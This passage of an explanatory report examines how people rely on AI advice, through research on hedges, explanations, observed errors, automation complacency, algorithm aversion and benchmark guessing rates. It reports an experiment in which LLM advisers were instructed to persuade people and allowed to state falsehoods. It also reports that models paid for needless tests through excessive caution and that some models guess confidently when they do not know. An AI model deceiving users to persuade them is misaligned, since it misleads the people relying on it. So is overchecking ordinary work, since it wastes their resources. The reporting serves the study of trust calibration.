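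Poelitz and colleagues calculated that if three models in the puzzle research hedged whenever their uncertainty was above its median, they would hedge on 57 to 68 percent of wrong moves and 41 to 48 percent of right ones. That ratio is below two, which is far too low for an AI that is usually right, and the hedges would do harm if users simply dropped the hedged answers. A less accurate AI needs a lower ratio for hedging to help, so these hedges might still help in a puzzle where most moves are wrong.

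Checking a hedged answer is better than rejecting it, because a user who checks a correct answer keeps it and loses only time. Some of the apparent harm in the puzzle study may be just this lost time, since the study also counted asking the AI to explain a correct move as not accepting it.

### Scores and highlighted words

In other experiments, people saw the AI's uncertainty as a number or a visual mark, and the results were mixed. In a study of breast cancer diagnosis, *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), people who saw low confidence scores trusted the AI less, agreed with it less, and took longer to reach a diagnosis. High scores raised trust slightly. The extra time suggests that low scores made people think more, but it doesn't by itself show that their judgment improved.

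*Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (2024) compared several ways of presenting a model's uncertainty. None of them reduced how often people switched to a wrong answer from the AI. Expressing the uncertainty as a calibrated frequency did help people adjust their reliance and confidence to how sure the model was. Both findings can be true because a model can be confident about a wrong answer.

Marking uncertainty in finer detail may backfire. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), uncertainty marks on individual tokens (the words or pieces of words a model produces) made people agree with the AI more overall. Marks on larger units made people less confident in their own final answers. One type of these larger-unit marks also led people to click fewer links and search the web less, perhaps because they felt the AI had already done the checking.

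### Do explanations raise trust in wrong answers?

Many chatbots now show a summary of their reasoning, and some show the full text the model produced before its answer. Researchers worry that this makes wrong answers more convincing, but the evidence is weaker than some of them suggest.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave people eight problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI's answer. Half the answers were wrong. The participants had finished high school, so they could follow an explanation but would struggle to solve the problems themselves. They earned 25 cents each time they judged correctly whether the AI was right. Each group of 25 people saw a different kind of explanation.

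| What participants saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60% | 54% |
| Full reasoning | 75% | 54% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66% | 51% |
| Argument for the answer | 74% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning and one-sided explanations make people accept answers whether they are right or wrong. Their data do not support this for reasoning, which raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points but did not change acceptance of wrong ones. One-sided explanations raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4 points. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers in each group, the margin of error is at least 14 points in either direction, so the experiment cannot show that one-sided explanations mislead people. The 7-point benefit of hearing both sides is also well within that margin.

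The study shows that a convincing explanation is a poor guide to whether an answer is right. When people said that the full reasoning had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, they judged the answer right 87 percent of the time, but only 56 percent of their judgements were correct. People who didn't find it helpful were correct 67 percent of the time. But people rated the reasoning after seeing the answer, so some may have called it helpful because they had already decided that the answer was right.

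Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested whether people notice flaws in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one AI judgement, with an explanation, about whether the behaviour in a picture and a short text was morally acceptable. Some explanations were sound, and others skipped a necessary step, contradicted themselves or included an invented detail. People reported an error in 69 percent of the explanations with contradictions and 66 percent of those with invented details, but in only 39 percent of those with a missing step. They reported errors in 16 percent of the sound explanations.

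Participants who missed an error trusted the AI about as much as those who had read a sound explanation. Average trust in every group was below the midpoint of the seven-point scale, so participants were not trusting it blindly. Because everyone saw some reasoning, the study cannot show whether reasoning raises trust compared with a verdict alone.

The researchers also varied the tone, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in a hedged version and "definitely" and "obvious" in a confident one. People reported errors in 50 percent of the hedged explanations, 47 percent of the neutral ones and 41 percent of the confident ones. Tone made no clear difference to how much they agreed with the verdict or trusted the AI, so a designer who tested the confident version only with a trust questionnaire would have missed the drop in reported errors.

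Park and colleagues interpret this to mean that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But their figures for tone seem to include the sound explanations, for which any reported error is a false alarm. The three percentages for tone average 46, close to the average of 48 for all four kinds of explanation and well below the 58 for the three flawed kinds. Part of the fall in reported errors could therefore be a drop in false alarms. The effect was strongest for missing steps, so a confident tone probably hid some real errors. It may work partly like the warm tone in the study by Yazan and colleagues, by making people less inclined to object to anything.

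### What do people with very high trust do with a hedge?

Users who treat AI as infallible might miss a hedge, notice it but give it little weight, or turn to a source that sounds more certain. None of these experiments reports the effect of hedges separately for people who already trusted AI highly. Poelitz and colleagues asked participants about their prior attitudes to AI, so they may have the data for a first comparison.

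*Adjust for Trust*, a 2025 paper, measures how much people say they trust an AI after each decision, then how they treat its next recommendation. Its hypothesis is that people with high trust will accept more wrong recommendations. The same design, with hedges added to some recommendations, would show whether these people respond less to hedges than others do.

On average, people notice hedges. In the puzzle study, perfectly placed hedges lowered the AI's apparent confidence in the hedged moves from 87 to 36 out of 100. Participants rated the same moves 46 for likely correctness, so they thought the AI was somewhat more likely to be right than it sounded. They still accepted about a third of these moves, all of which were wrong. Participants seem to have partly discounted the hedges, but an average cannot show whether most people discounted them a little or a few ignored them completely.

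A person with high trust can take a hedge seriously and still follow the answer. Suppose an AI hedges six times as often on wrong answers as on right ones, and two users know this. The first thinks the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time, so a hedge raises the odds of an error from 3:7 to 18:7, or a 72 percent chance. The second thinks the AI is wrong 1 percent of the time, so a hedge raises the odds from 1:99 to 6:99, or less than a 6 percent chance. To an observer, the second user would seem to ignore the hedge, although it made that user's estimate of the chance of an error almost six times as high.

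A user who gives no weight at all to the possibility of error starts with odds of zero, so a hedge that multiplies those odds by six leaves them at zero. Placing hedges better cannot help, because this user has to explain each one in a way that leaves the answer intact, perhaps as politeness or as a disclaimer that the company's lawyers insisted on. These explanations are easy to believe because they are sometimes true.

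We don't know whether such users would switch to a more confident source. The experiments gave each person one AI and, at most, let them look the answer up, question the AI or rely on themselves instead. To find out, researchers could offer people two equally accurate assistants, one of which hedges, and see which one the most trusting participants choose.

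## Do observed errors correct the belief?

Seeing an AI make mistakes can correct a user's belief in it, but mostly when the user learns for certain that it was wrong. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, implies that how much a mistake should change the belief depends on how sure the user was beforehand.

Suppose an AI and a reference book disagree about which of two rivers is longer, so exactly one of them is right. The book is right 95 percent of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the AI's.

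Now take a user who thinks the AI is right 90 percent of the time, and imagine 1,000 questions like this one. The user expects the AI to get 900 right. The book gets 45 of those wrong, which makes 45 disagreements. Of the 100 questions the AI gets wrong, the book gets 95 right, which makes another 95 disagreements. The AI is right in 45 of the 140 disagreements, so the user should now give its answer about a 32 percent chance of being right.

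If *p* is the user's estimate of the AI's accuracy and *r* is the accuracy of the book, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

*p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)*r*].

A user who thinks the AI is right 99.9 percent of the time should still give its answer about a 98 percent chance of being right after a book contradicts it. This is rational, because if the AI really is that accurate, the book is wrong in about 50 of every 51 disagreements. The user can still change their mind, because a second independent book that agrees with the first lowers the chance to 73 percent, and a third lowers it to 13 percent.

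If a user is 100 percent sure of the AI, the formula still gives 100 percent no matter how many books contradict it, and a hedge couldn't change the user's estimate either. The user can only conclude that the books are unreliable. Some of the library patrons who became defensive about books that didn't exist may have concluded in the same way that the librarians were unreliable.

### How firmly people hold an estimate

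Two users can both expect an AI to be right 99 percent of the time and react very differently to its errors. Statisticians describe the difference with a beta distribution, written Beta(*a*, *b*). It treats an opinion as a record of *a* right answers and *b* wrong ones, like Ben's 39 right answers out of 40 in the earlier example. The expected accuracy is *a* / (*a* + *b*), and each new answer adds one to *a* if it is right or to *b* if it is wrong.

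A newcomer with a vague good impression of the AI might hold Beta(9.9, 0.1), which is worth a record of only 10 answers. (A tenth of an error is an odd thing to remember, but only the proportions and the total matter.) A long-standing user might hold Beta(990, 10), a record of 1,000 answers. Both expect 99 percent accuracy. If the AI then makes five errors in a row, their estimates become

9.9 / 15 = 66 percent and 990 / 1,005 ≈ 98.5 percent.

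The same five errors lengthen the newcomer's record of answers by half but barely change the long-standing user's. It would take 500 straight errors to bring the long-standing user down to 66 percent.

A sensible person with the longer record would react sooner. An AI that is right 99 percent of the time has about a 1 in 10 billion chance of getting five independent questions in a row wrong, so after five straight errors the user should suspect that something has changed, such as the model or the kind of question. The beta calculation leaves this out because it assumes the AI's accuracy stays the same.

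Correcting the belief therefore takes two steps, and users can fail at either. They have to accept that a particular answer was wrong, and then lower their opinion of the system because of it.

### Why reliable systems teach little about their failures

A very accurate AI makes few errors for its users to learn from, and they miss most of those. Suppose an AI is right 99 percent of the time, and someone asks it ten questions a day and checks one answer in twenty. In 200 days the AI gives 2,000 answers, 20 of them wrong, and the user catches one. If the user assumes the unchecked answers were all right, they will put the AI's accuracy at 99.95 percent. With an AI that is right only 80 percent of the time, the same user would catch an error about every ten days.

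The problem feeds on itself, because a user who trusts the system more will probably check less and so catch even fewer errors. (Whether a check is worth its cost is a separate question.)

Automation researchers encountered this problem in cockpits. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine detected malfunctions, and they had to catch any it missed. The routine detected a constant share of malfunctions for some participants, either high or low, and switched between the two every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were much worse at catching its failures than people with the switching one.

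A closely matching experiment from the same group suggests that high reliability was not what made people complacent. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, tested 24 adults with a routine that caught either 14 or 9 of the 16 malfunctions in each ten-minute block. When the catch rate stayed constant, people whose routine missed seven malfunctions per block were not significantly more alert than people whose routine missed two.

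Detection depended on whether the routine's reliability varied. People with the varying routine were soon catching more than 80 percent of its failures, while the others continued to catch few. Parasuraman and colleagues had expected this because they thought people form a fixed idea of a device when they first use it and keep that idea if the device keeps behaving the same way. However, the groups were small, and even the more reliable routine caught only 87.5 percent of malfunctions, so the experiment cannot show what happens with a system that is right 99 percent of the time.

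The experimenters had told all participants that the routine was not completely reliable, so ignorance of its fallibility does not explain the result. Only participants who were already watching the gauges could discover that the routine had failed, which may be part of the explanation. When the routine missed a malfunction, a green "OK" light stayed on, and if the participant missed it too, the fault corrected itself after ten seconds.

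Attention also played a large part. In the 1993 study, people who only had to watch the gauges caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the routine was, but people did badly when they had two other tasks to perform. Someone who reads a chatbot's answers in between other work is in a similar position, and may miss its errors without holding any particular belief about the chatbot.

### Learning from an adviser that is always wrong

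Jones and colleagues directly tested whether people notice that an AI adviser is unreliable. In each of their four experiments, participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and answered those five again.

The adviser built a track record over the first four conversations, arguing for the right answer in all four, two or none of them, depending on the group. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer, and the team recorded whether the participant switched. The adviser was usually an LLM, GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth. The team told it to be as persuasive as possible and allowed it to say false things.

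Some participants saw the correct answer after every conversation, and others never did. The table shows how many adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Experiment | Adviser | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser had been right every time | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | LLM | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | LLM | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
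| 3 | LLM | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | LLM | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 3 | One-line hint from an AI | Yes | 25% | – | 6% |
| 3 | One-line hint from an AI | No | 19% | – | 16% |
| 4 | LLM | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4 | Another participant | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Comparisons within a row are safer than comparisons between experiments, because the fifth question differed. In the first two experiments, participants were very unsure of it, with an average confidence of 21 to 23 percent. In the third, it was the question they had answered correctly with the most confidence. In the fourth, they were about 90 percent confident but right only half the time.

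People learned from feedback. The 123 students in the first experiment followed the adviser with a perfect record much more often than the one that had been wrong all four times. Even so, 61 percent sided with the adviser that had always been wrong. These students had little idea of the answer themselves, though, and Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of people this unsure would have switched by chance.

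The third experiment, with 420 students, is a harder test because the adviser argued against something people knew. Among students who got feedback, 21 percent still gave up a right answer on the advice of an adviser that had always been wrong. The team estimated the chance rate at only about 3 percent, but could not clearly distinguish the result from chance (*p* = 0.067).

Participants in the first three experiments earned nothing extra for right answers, so feedback was enough to change their behaviour without a bonus. Feedback therefore probably explains at least part of the improvement in Shaw and Nave's third puzzle experiment, which combined the two.

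Without feedback, the adviser's record did not affect how persuasive it was. In the second experiment, with 128 students, an adviser that had been wrong all four times was as persuasive as one that had been right every time. In the third experiment, where the team assigned feedback at random, the always-wrong adviser was slightly more persuasive, though the gap could easily be due to chance.

### Why did people learn nothing without feedback?

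In the first four conversations of the second experiment, when the adviser disagreed with participants, they changed their answer 83 percent of the time if it was always right and 53 percent of the time if it was always wrong. They therefore kept a right answer against a persuasive false argument nearly half the time, but this did not make them warier of the same adviser in the fifth conversation.

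Jones and colleagues suggest that these people felt sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. On this account, they completed only part of the first step of correcting a belief and never reached the second.

Their caution was more reasonable than it looks. To keep the comparison fair, the team had every adviser agree with the participant twice and disagree twice. The always-right adviser agreed when the participant was right and disagreed when the participant was wrong, while the always-wrong one did the reverse. A participant who didn't know the answers could tell the two apart only by the quality of their arguments.

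Participants' own certainty was also a poor guide, since 45 percent of the answers they gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. In terms of the earlier example, their certainty was like a reference book that is right only 55 percent of the time (*r* = 0.55). With that value, a user who expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time should still give its answer an 88 percent chance of being right after a disagreement. Participants who knew how often they were confidently wrong would have had little reason to blame the adviser.

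This also limits how far the result applies. In earlier research that Jones and colleagues cite, people could judge human advisers without feedback when the advice was a number, such as the year of a historical event. An adviser who dates the American constitution to 1450 is clearly unreliable. A wrong choice between two plausible-sounding options gives no such clue. Many questions that people ask a chatbot fall between these two cases, since a long answer may include at least one detail that the user knows.

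People's opinions of the adviser changed more than their behaviour did. In the second experiment, participants said the always-wrong adviser made incorrect statements more often than the always-right one (4.0 versus 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In the first experiment, participants rated their willingness to follow the always-wrong adviser in real life at 2.5 out of 7, shortly after most had adopted its answer. Continuing to follow an AI after it has made errors is therefore weak evidence that someone thinks it cannot err.

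People who said they had more expertise in physics, logic or probability were not clearly harder to persuade, though people who enjoy effortful thinking were slightly harder.

### How much credit does a good record earn?

In the fourth experiment, 263 people got advice from either an LLM or another participant and received feedback. In the first conversation, before the adviser had a track record, the LLM persuaded 83 percent of the people who disagreed with it, while human advisers persuaded 50 percent.

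Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in LLMs starts high and that people lose it rather than gain it. After four right answers, the LLM's success rate rose only from 83 to 90 percent, which could be chance. But the LLM was arguing for the truth in most of the first conversations behind the 83 percent, which made success easier. Compared with first conversations in which it argued for the truth only half the time, as it did in the fifth, its success rate rose from 74 to 90 percent (*p* = 0.041). A good record may therefore increase trust, though there isn't much room for it to rise.

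A perfect record helped the LLM much more than it helped the human advisers. This may have more to do with what the advisers wrote than with special faith in machines. Even when arguing for the right answer, the humans said something false in 35 percent of conversations, compared with about 5 percent for the LLM. One human adviser claimed that Mount Everest is less than a mile tall. Being told that such an adviser had the right answer doesn't make the adviser's reasoning look any better.

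The results for human advisers don't measure trust in humans either, because the instructions only mentioned "an advisor", and 53 percent of the people who had talked to a human thought it was an AI. Those people were about as easy to persuade as the ones who correctly guessed human.

### How ordinary chatbots differ

The advisers in these experiments were instructed to win the argument, unlike most chatbots. This probably made the wrong ones more persuasive than an ordinary chatbot that makes a mistake. Even so, the LLMs conceded in 8 percent of the conversations in which they defended a false answer, but in only 1 of the 1,467 in which they defended a true one. When an LLM conceded to someone who had disagreed with it, that person adopted the LLM's original answer only 8 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent when it did not concede.

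A chatbot without such orders might concede more often when a user objects, and so give users some of the feedback these participants lacked. That would help only if it conceded mainly when it was wrong.

Participants also received no bonus based on their answers, had at most five short conversations in one sitting, and got either completely reliable feedback or none. The results without feedback apply better to someone who takes a chatbot's advice on a job application, because feedback comes months later and a rejection might have nothing to do with the advice. The results with feedback apply better to a programmer, who finds out in seconds if code won't run.

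### Abandoning a better forecaster

In other experiments, people have been too quick to give up on a machine. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) let people choose whether a bonus would depend on a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, usually their own. The task was to predict how well business students had done on their course, or where American states ranked by number of airline passengers. Before choosing, some participants saw the model make 10 or 15 forecasts, each followed by the true result.

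The model beat people in all five studies. In the airline task, its average error was about half theirs. But in all four studies that compared people who had seen the model perform with people who hadn't, those who had were less likely to choose it. In three of the four, this was clearly true even of people who had seen the model outperform the human. Seeing a human's forecasts, which were worse, did not make people significantly less likely to choose the human.

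Participants in these studies saw the model make many errors. When it predicted a student's rank in percentiles, it missed by about 23 points on average, so most of its 15 forecasts must have looked wrong. The finding therefore doesn't show that one mistake drives people away, though Dietvorst and colleagues encourage that reading with their example of a driver who loses confidence in a GPS after one bad route. That reading would also fit the perfect automation schema, which predicts that trust collapses after an error.

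The participants' beliefs became more accurate. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to get 30 of the 50 states exactly right, when it got 6. Those who had seen ten of its forecasts expected 15, which was still too optimistic but much closer. Their choices got worse, however, because the bonus depended on how the model compared with them, and the model was better.

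The same numbers give a rough idea of how firmly people held their first impression. They began by expecting 61 percent of the forecasts to be perfect, then typically saw about 1.2 perfect forecasts out of 10. If the first impression was worth a record of six forecasts, the new estimate should be

(6 × 0.61 + 1.2) / (6 + 10) ≈ 30 percent,

which is what they reported, on average. Participants seem to have held a high opinion of the model very loosely, as people might with a program they have only just heard of. A person who has used a chatbot every day for two years has a much longer record to set against ten bad answers.

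Some of these results show a decline in reliance on the model rather than a collapse. In the largest study, among participants who thought the model was more likely than they were to make perfect forecasts, seeing it perform lowered the share who bet on it from 63 to 55 percent.

People also reject the model for reasons other than a low opinion of it. Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Since a slight change leaves most of the errors in place, part of the aversion may be reluctance to hand over control.

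### Following a robot that has gone wrong

In an experiment in a real building, people followed a robot even after they had seen it get lost. Georgia Tech Research Institute's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes how 42 volunteers, most of them students, followed a robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room. For some of them, the robot first went into the wrong room and circled twice. The researchers then filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. The robot pointed to an exit at the back of the building, away from the signposted doorway where the volunteers had entered.

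In the main test, all 26 volunteers followed the robot, although half of them had seen it go wrong minutes earlier. Computerworld mistakenly reports that all 26 had seen it go wrong. In smaller tests, volunteers followed the robot even after an experimenter told them it was broken. Computerworld reports that when the robot directed people to a dark room with furniture piled inside, two followed its directions and two stood beside it instead of leaving through a fire exit.

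Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, said that people seem to believe such robots "would never make mistakes or have any kind of fault". The volunteers' behaviour doesn't establish that they believed this. Half the volunteers in the main test had just seen the robot make a mistake. The volunteers had smoke in front of them and little time to think, and the robot was pointing to an exit, so following it was not an obviously bad choice. They may also have assumed that someone responsible for the building had put it there. The researchers themselves suggest that the robot became an "authority figure" under the pressure of the emergency.

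The same team found the opposite in an online simulation, reported in *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2016). Participants steered through a virtual office behind a robot that led them to a meeting room, either directly or by a roundabout route. Then a message announced a fire and gave them 30 seconds to get out. Of those whose robot had gone directly, 71 percent still followed it, compared with 24 percent of those whose robot had taken the roundabout route.

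The obvious difference between the simulation and the real building is danger, since a countdown on a screen is less frightening than smoke in a corridor. Participants in the simulation also had to say, just before the alarm, whether the robot had guided them well. After the roundabout route, only 36 percent said yes. People who have just given a robot a bad rating may be less willing to follow it. In the real building, the volunteers filled in a survey about robots and read an unrelated magazine article, which may have let them forget the earlier mistake.

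The lost trust was also easy to win back. When the robot displayed a message during the emergency promising to be a better guide "this time," people followed it about as often as the robot that had made no mistake. An apology shown at that moment also worked, as did the message "This exit is closer." The exit was about as far away as the signposted one, but participants followed the robot without checking. Apologies and promises made straight after the bad trip had no significant effect.

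One of the robot researchers later argued in MIT Sloan Management Review's *In AI We Trust — Too Much?* that people overtrust technology because they believe it works most of the time, and that they rarely trust it too little. The explanation fits the beta example, in which a long run of successes outweighs a few errors. The claim that undertrust is rare is harder to accept, because three-quarters of participants in the team's own simulation stopped following a robot after one slow trip.

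### When trust collapses and when it persists

The studies disagree less once it is clear what people knew about the errors and what else they could do.

| Study | Did people know about the errors? | What they could do instead | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parasuraman and colleagues, constant routine | Only if they were watching | Watch the gauges more, while doing two other tasks | They missed many later failures |
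| Jones and colleagues, no feedback | They could only suspect them | Keep their own answer | They followed the adviser as much as one that was always right |
| Jones and colleagues, feedback | Yes, after every conversation | Keep their own answer | They followed the adviser much less |
| Dietvorst and colleagues | Yes, after every forecast | Bet on a human, usually themselves | Fewer bet on the model |
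| Robinette and colleagues, simulation | Yes, and they had just rated the robot | Follow the exit signs | 24 percent followed it, compared with 71 percent |
| Georgia Tech Research Institute, real building | Yes, for half of those in the main test | Leave the way they came in | Everyone in the main test followed it |

In every case where trust fell sharply, people knew that the machine had done badly. This condition has the best support, because Jones and colleagues randomly varied feedback in their third experiment and kept everything else the same. The other conditions come from comparing studies that differ in many ways at once, so they are more like educated guesses.

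The experiment in the real building shows that knowing about a robot's error isn't enough to stop people from following it. Pressure is one likely reason, since someone with seconds to choose may follow the instruction in front of them. The kind of error may matter too. A person could think a robot is bad at finding a conference room but good at pointing to the right exit. In the studies by Dietvorst and colleagues, by contrast, the model's past errors and future forecasts were on the same task.

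How people respond to errors also depends on whether they have an alternative they like. Participants were more willing to choose the statistical model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own, although the comparison is across separate studies. Someone who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar illness has no forecast of their own to use instead, so they might return to the chatbot with another question even after a confirmed mistake.

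By these standards, everyday chatbot use makes the belief more likely to persist. Users have often had a long run of apparently good answers, they seldom get quick confirmation that an answer was wrong, and the chatbot can fluently defend what it said. Trust is more likely to fall sharply among new users who expected near-perfection, or where mistakes are quick and easy to see.

None of these studies identified people who were completely certain of the machine beforehand. The 21 percent who still followed an adviser after four confirmed failures may include some such people, but may also include people who found the adviser's last argument convincing.

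Even a confirmed error can fail to correct the belief if the user decides that it doesn't count. Companies often replace the models behind their chatbots, so a user can fairly point out that last year's mistake came from an older model. But to be consistent, they should also discount the answers that model got right.

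## When is it reasonable to defer to an AI?

Deferring to an AI is reasonable when it is more likely to be right than the user and checking its answer would take more effort than the check is worth. Sharma and colleagues point out that deference is not harmful in itself. On many subjects, the best AI models can now draw on far more knowledge than the people who consult them.

### The case for deference

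GPQA Diamond is a test of 198 hard science questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports on its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* results page that experts with PhDs get 65 percent of them right, while skilled non-experts get 34 percent, even when they can search the web. AI models passed the experts' score in 2024, and the leading ones now get nearly all the questions right. When a non-expert disagrees with one of these models about such a question, the model is much more likely to be right, even if the non-expert has spent a while searching.

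Artificial Analysis's own test, AA-Omniscience, asks factual questions about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. A model's net score is its percentage of right answers minus its percentage of wrong ones, and declining to answer is not penalized. In November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they were wrong nearly as often as they were right. A year later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 67, after Artificial Analysis had removed questions that had become too easy.

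Some recent AI results are ones that no expert could have looked up. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that in prerelease testing the models solved two open problems in the physics of black holes. They also formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours, writing it in a form that a computer can check. Accepting a formal proof takes little deference to the AI that wrote it, because a separate program checks every step, but most chatbot answers come with no such check.

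Rejecting good advice also leads to mistakes. In experiments described earlier, people who overrode a fairly accurate AI were more likely to add an error than to fix one, and many people bet on their own forecasts even though a statistical model's forecasts were better.

Those experiments measured lost correct answers and worse bets. In *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (2026), Chu and Huang measured the cost of excessive caution, but they tested LLMs, so their results don't show how people behave. They wrote 324 scenarios in which a model works with an unreliable partner and makes three decisions in a row, such as whether to use the partner's work, pay to test it or take over the job. They specified how likely the partner was to fail and what everything cost, so they could calculate the cheapest choice at every step.

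In 74 of the scenarios, the model could pay to test one of two partners before using their work. Skipping the test was the cheapest choice in 32 of these, but Claude Sonnet 5 paid for a test in 29 of the 32 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. The seven models bought 108 unnecessary tests between them. Sixty-one of these would have been useless even if they had been free, because they could not have led to a better decision.

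One needless test could add little to the total cost. In a scenario about an archive, a test cost 0.30 and lowered the expected loss by only 0.046, which raised the expected total cost by about 2.5 percent. Someone who checks dozens of answers a day would incur that added cost repeatedly. One model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made the best choice at all three steps in 314 of the 324 scenarios, so an unreliable adviser does not make overchecking inevitable.

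### How uneven is AI reliability?

An AI's accuracy can vary widely between kinds of task, even when its average score is high. One test, GDP.pdf, asks models to work through long professional documents and gives credit only if the response meets every criterion set by experts. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a top score of 33.2 percent, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A model can score that low even if most of what it writes is right. The test has 100 documents and 1,275 criteria, or nearly 13 per document, and a model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time would meet all 13 only about a third of the time. A user who accepts everything in such a response will usually accept at least one mistake.

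Models also differ in what they do when they don't know something. AA-Omniscience measures this with what the company calls a hallucination rate, though "guessing rate" describes it better. The rate was 4 percent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) reported in October. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put it at 59 percent for GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting. The formula is

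guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined).

The guessing rate leaves out right answers, so Astra's 59 percent does not mean that it is wrong 59 percent of the time. A model that answered 99 of 100 questions correctly and guessed wrongly on the last would have a guessing rate of 100 percent, and a program that replied "I don't know" to everything would have a rate of zero. On the company's latest leaderboard, a very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate, 8 percent.

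The published scores are enough to work out roughly how often some of the models were wrong:

| Model and effort setting | Right | Wrong | Declined or partial | Guessing rate | Wrong, as a share of full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
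| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |

GPT-6.2 Astra got more questions right than any model except Fable 5.2. Its share of right answers was therefore between about 65 and 79 percent, and it was wrong on between 12 and 21 percent of all questions.

The last column matters most to someone deciding whether to believe an answer. It probably overstates the risk on everyday matters, because the questions are hard by design. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) drew its original 6,000 questions from academic and industry sources on 42 topics. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions, and the models have to write their own answers instead of choosing from options.

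A model with a low guessing rate isn't necessarily the best one to consult. Out of 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gives 31 more right answers than Argon and 10 more wrong ones. If declining to answer does no harm, Fable is the better choice unless the harm from a wrong answer is more than about three times the benefit of a right one. Fable might therefore be better for a pub quiz, and Argon for questions about drug interactions.

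Other measures give very different numbers. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave the model's hallucination rate as 4.2 percent, then as 2 percent a few hours later. Artificial Analysis put the same model at about 50 percent. Figures that far apart must come from measuring different things, so a user who sees a "hallucination rate" needs to know what it is a percentage of.

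The figures also go out of date quickly. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the guessing rate of OpenAI's leading model had fallen from 92 to 51 percent with the release of GPT-6 Astra. Two months later, GPT-6.2 Astra raised it to 59 percent. The rate also varies with the effort setting, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 11 percent on high and 4 percent on medium.

### Should an authority's judgement replace your own?

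Philosophers were debating deference to human experts long before chatbots existed. Linda Zagzebski holds that when someone is an authority on a subject, their judgement should replace your own reasons for a belief, rather than be weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what it would mean to apply this view, called preemptionism, to AI.

The main argument for preemptionism is based on the authority's track record. If an adviser is right more often than you are, letting your own opinion interfere tends to make you less accurate. This is why the random doubter in the 100-question example did worse than the deferential user.

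Jennifer Lackey objects that preemptionism leaves people with no defence when an authority makes a mistake. Suppose a chatbot recommends ten times the usual dose of a drug. A nurse who knows the usual dose would normally be alarmed, but a nurse who follows preemptionism has let the chatbot's judgement replace that knowledge and so has no grounds for alarm. A preemptionist can reply that such an absurd answer is evidence that the chatbot is not an authority on doses. This reply concedes much of the objection, because the nurse can only recognise the answer as absurd by using the knowledge that was supposed to have been replaced.

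The main alternative is the total evidence view, which treats an authority's judgement as one strong reason among others. In practice the two views often recommend the same answer. Suppose a question has two possible answers, the AI is right 90 percent of the time, the user is right 60 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the odds that the AI is the one who is right are

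(0.9 × 0.4) : (0.1 × 0.6) = 0.36 : 0.06, or 6 to 1.

A user who weighs all the evidence properly will therefore side with the AI in every disagreement, just as a preemptionist would, but their confidence will differ. The preemptionist is always 90 percent sure, while the other user is 93 percent sure when the AI agrees with them and 86 percent sure when it disagrees. An error is thus twice as likely after a disagreement. An opinion too weak to overrule the AI can still show where a check is most likely to find an error, and a preemptionist ignores that information.

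The two views lead to different answers only when the user has better evidence than the AI. For example, a patient may know about an allergy they never mentioned to the chatbot. A preemptionist could say that the chatbot was never an authority on this patient's allergies, and much of the disagreement is then about how narrowly to define an authority's subject.

Lange defends a version of the total evidence view in which the user defers by default to an AI that has earned it, but holds back in four situations:

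- The question lies outside the area in which people have validated the AI.
- There is evidence that the AI is biased or keeps making the same errors.
- A human or another AI of similar reliability disagrees.
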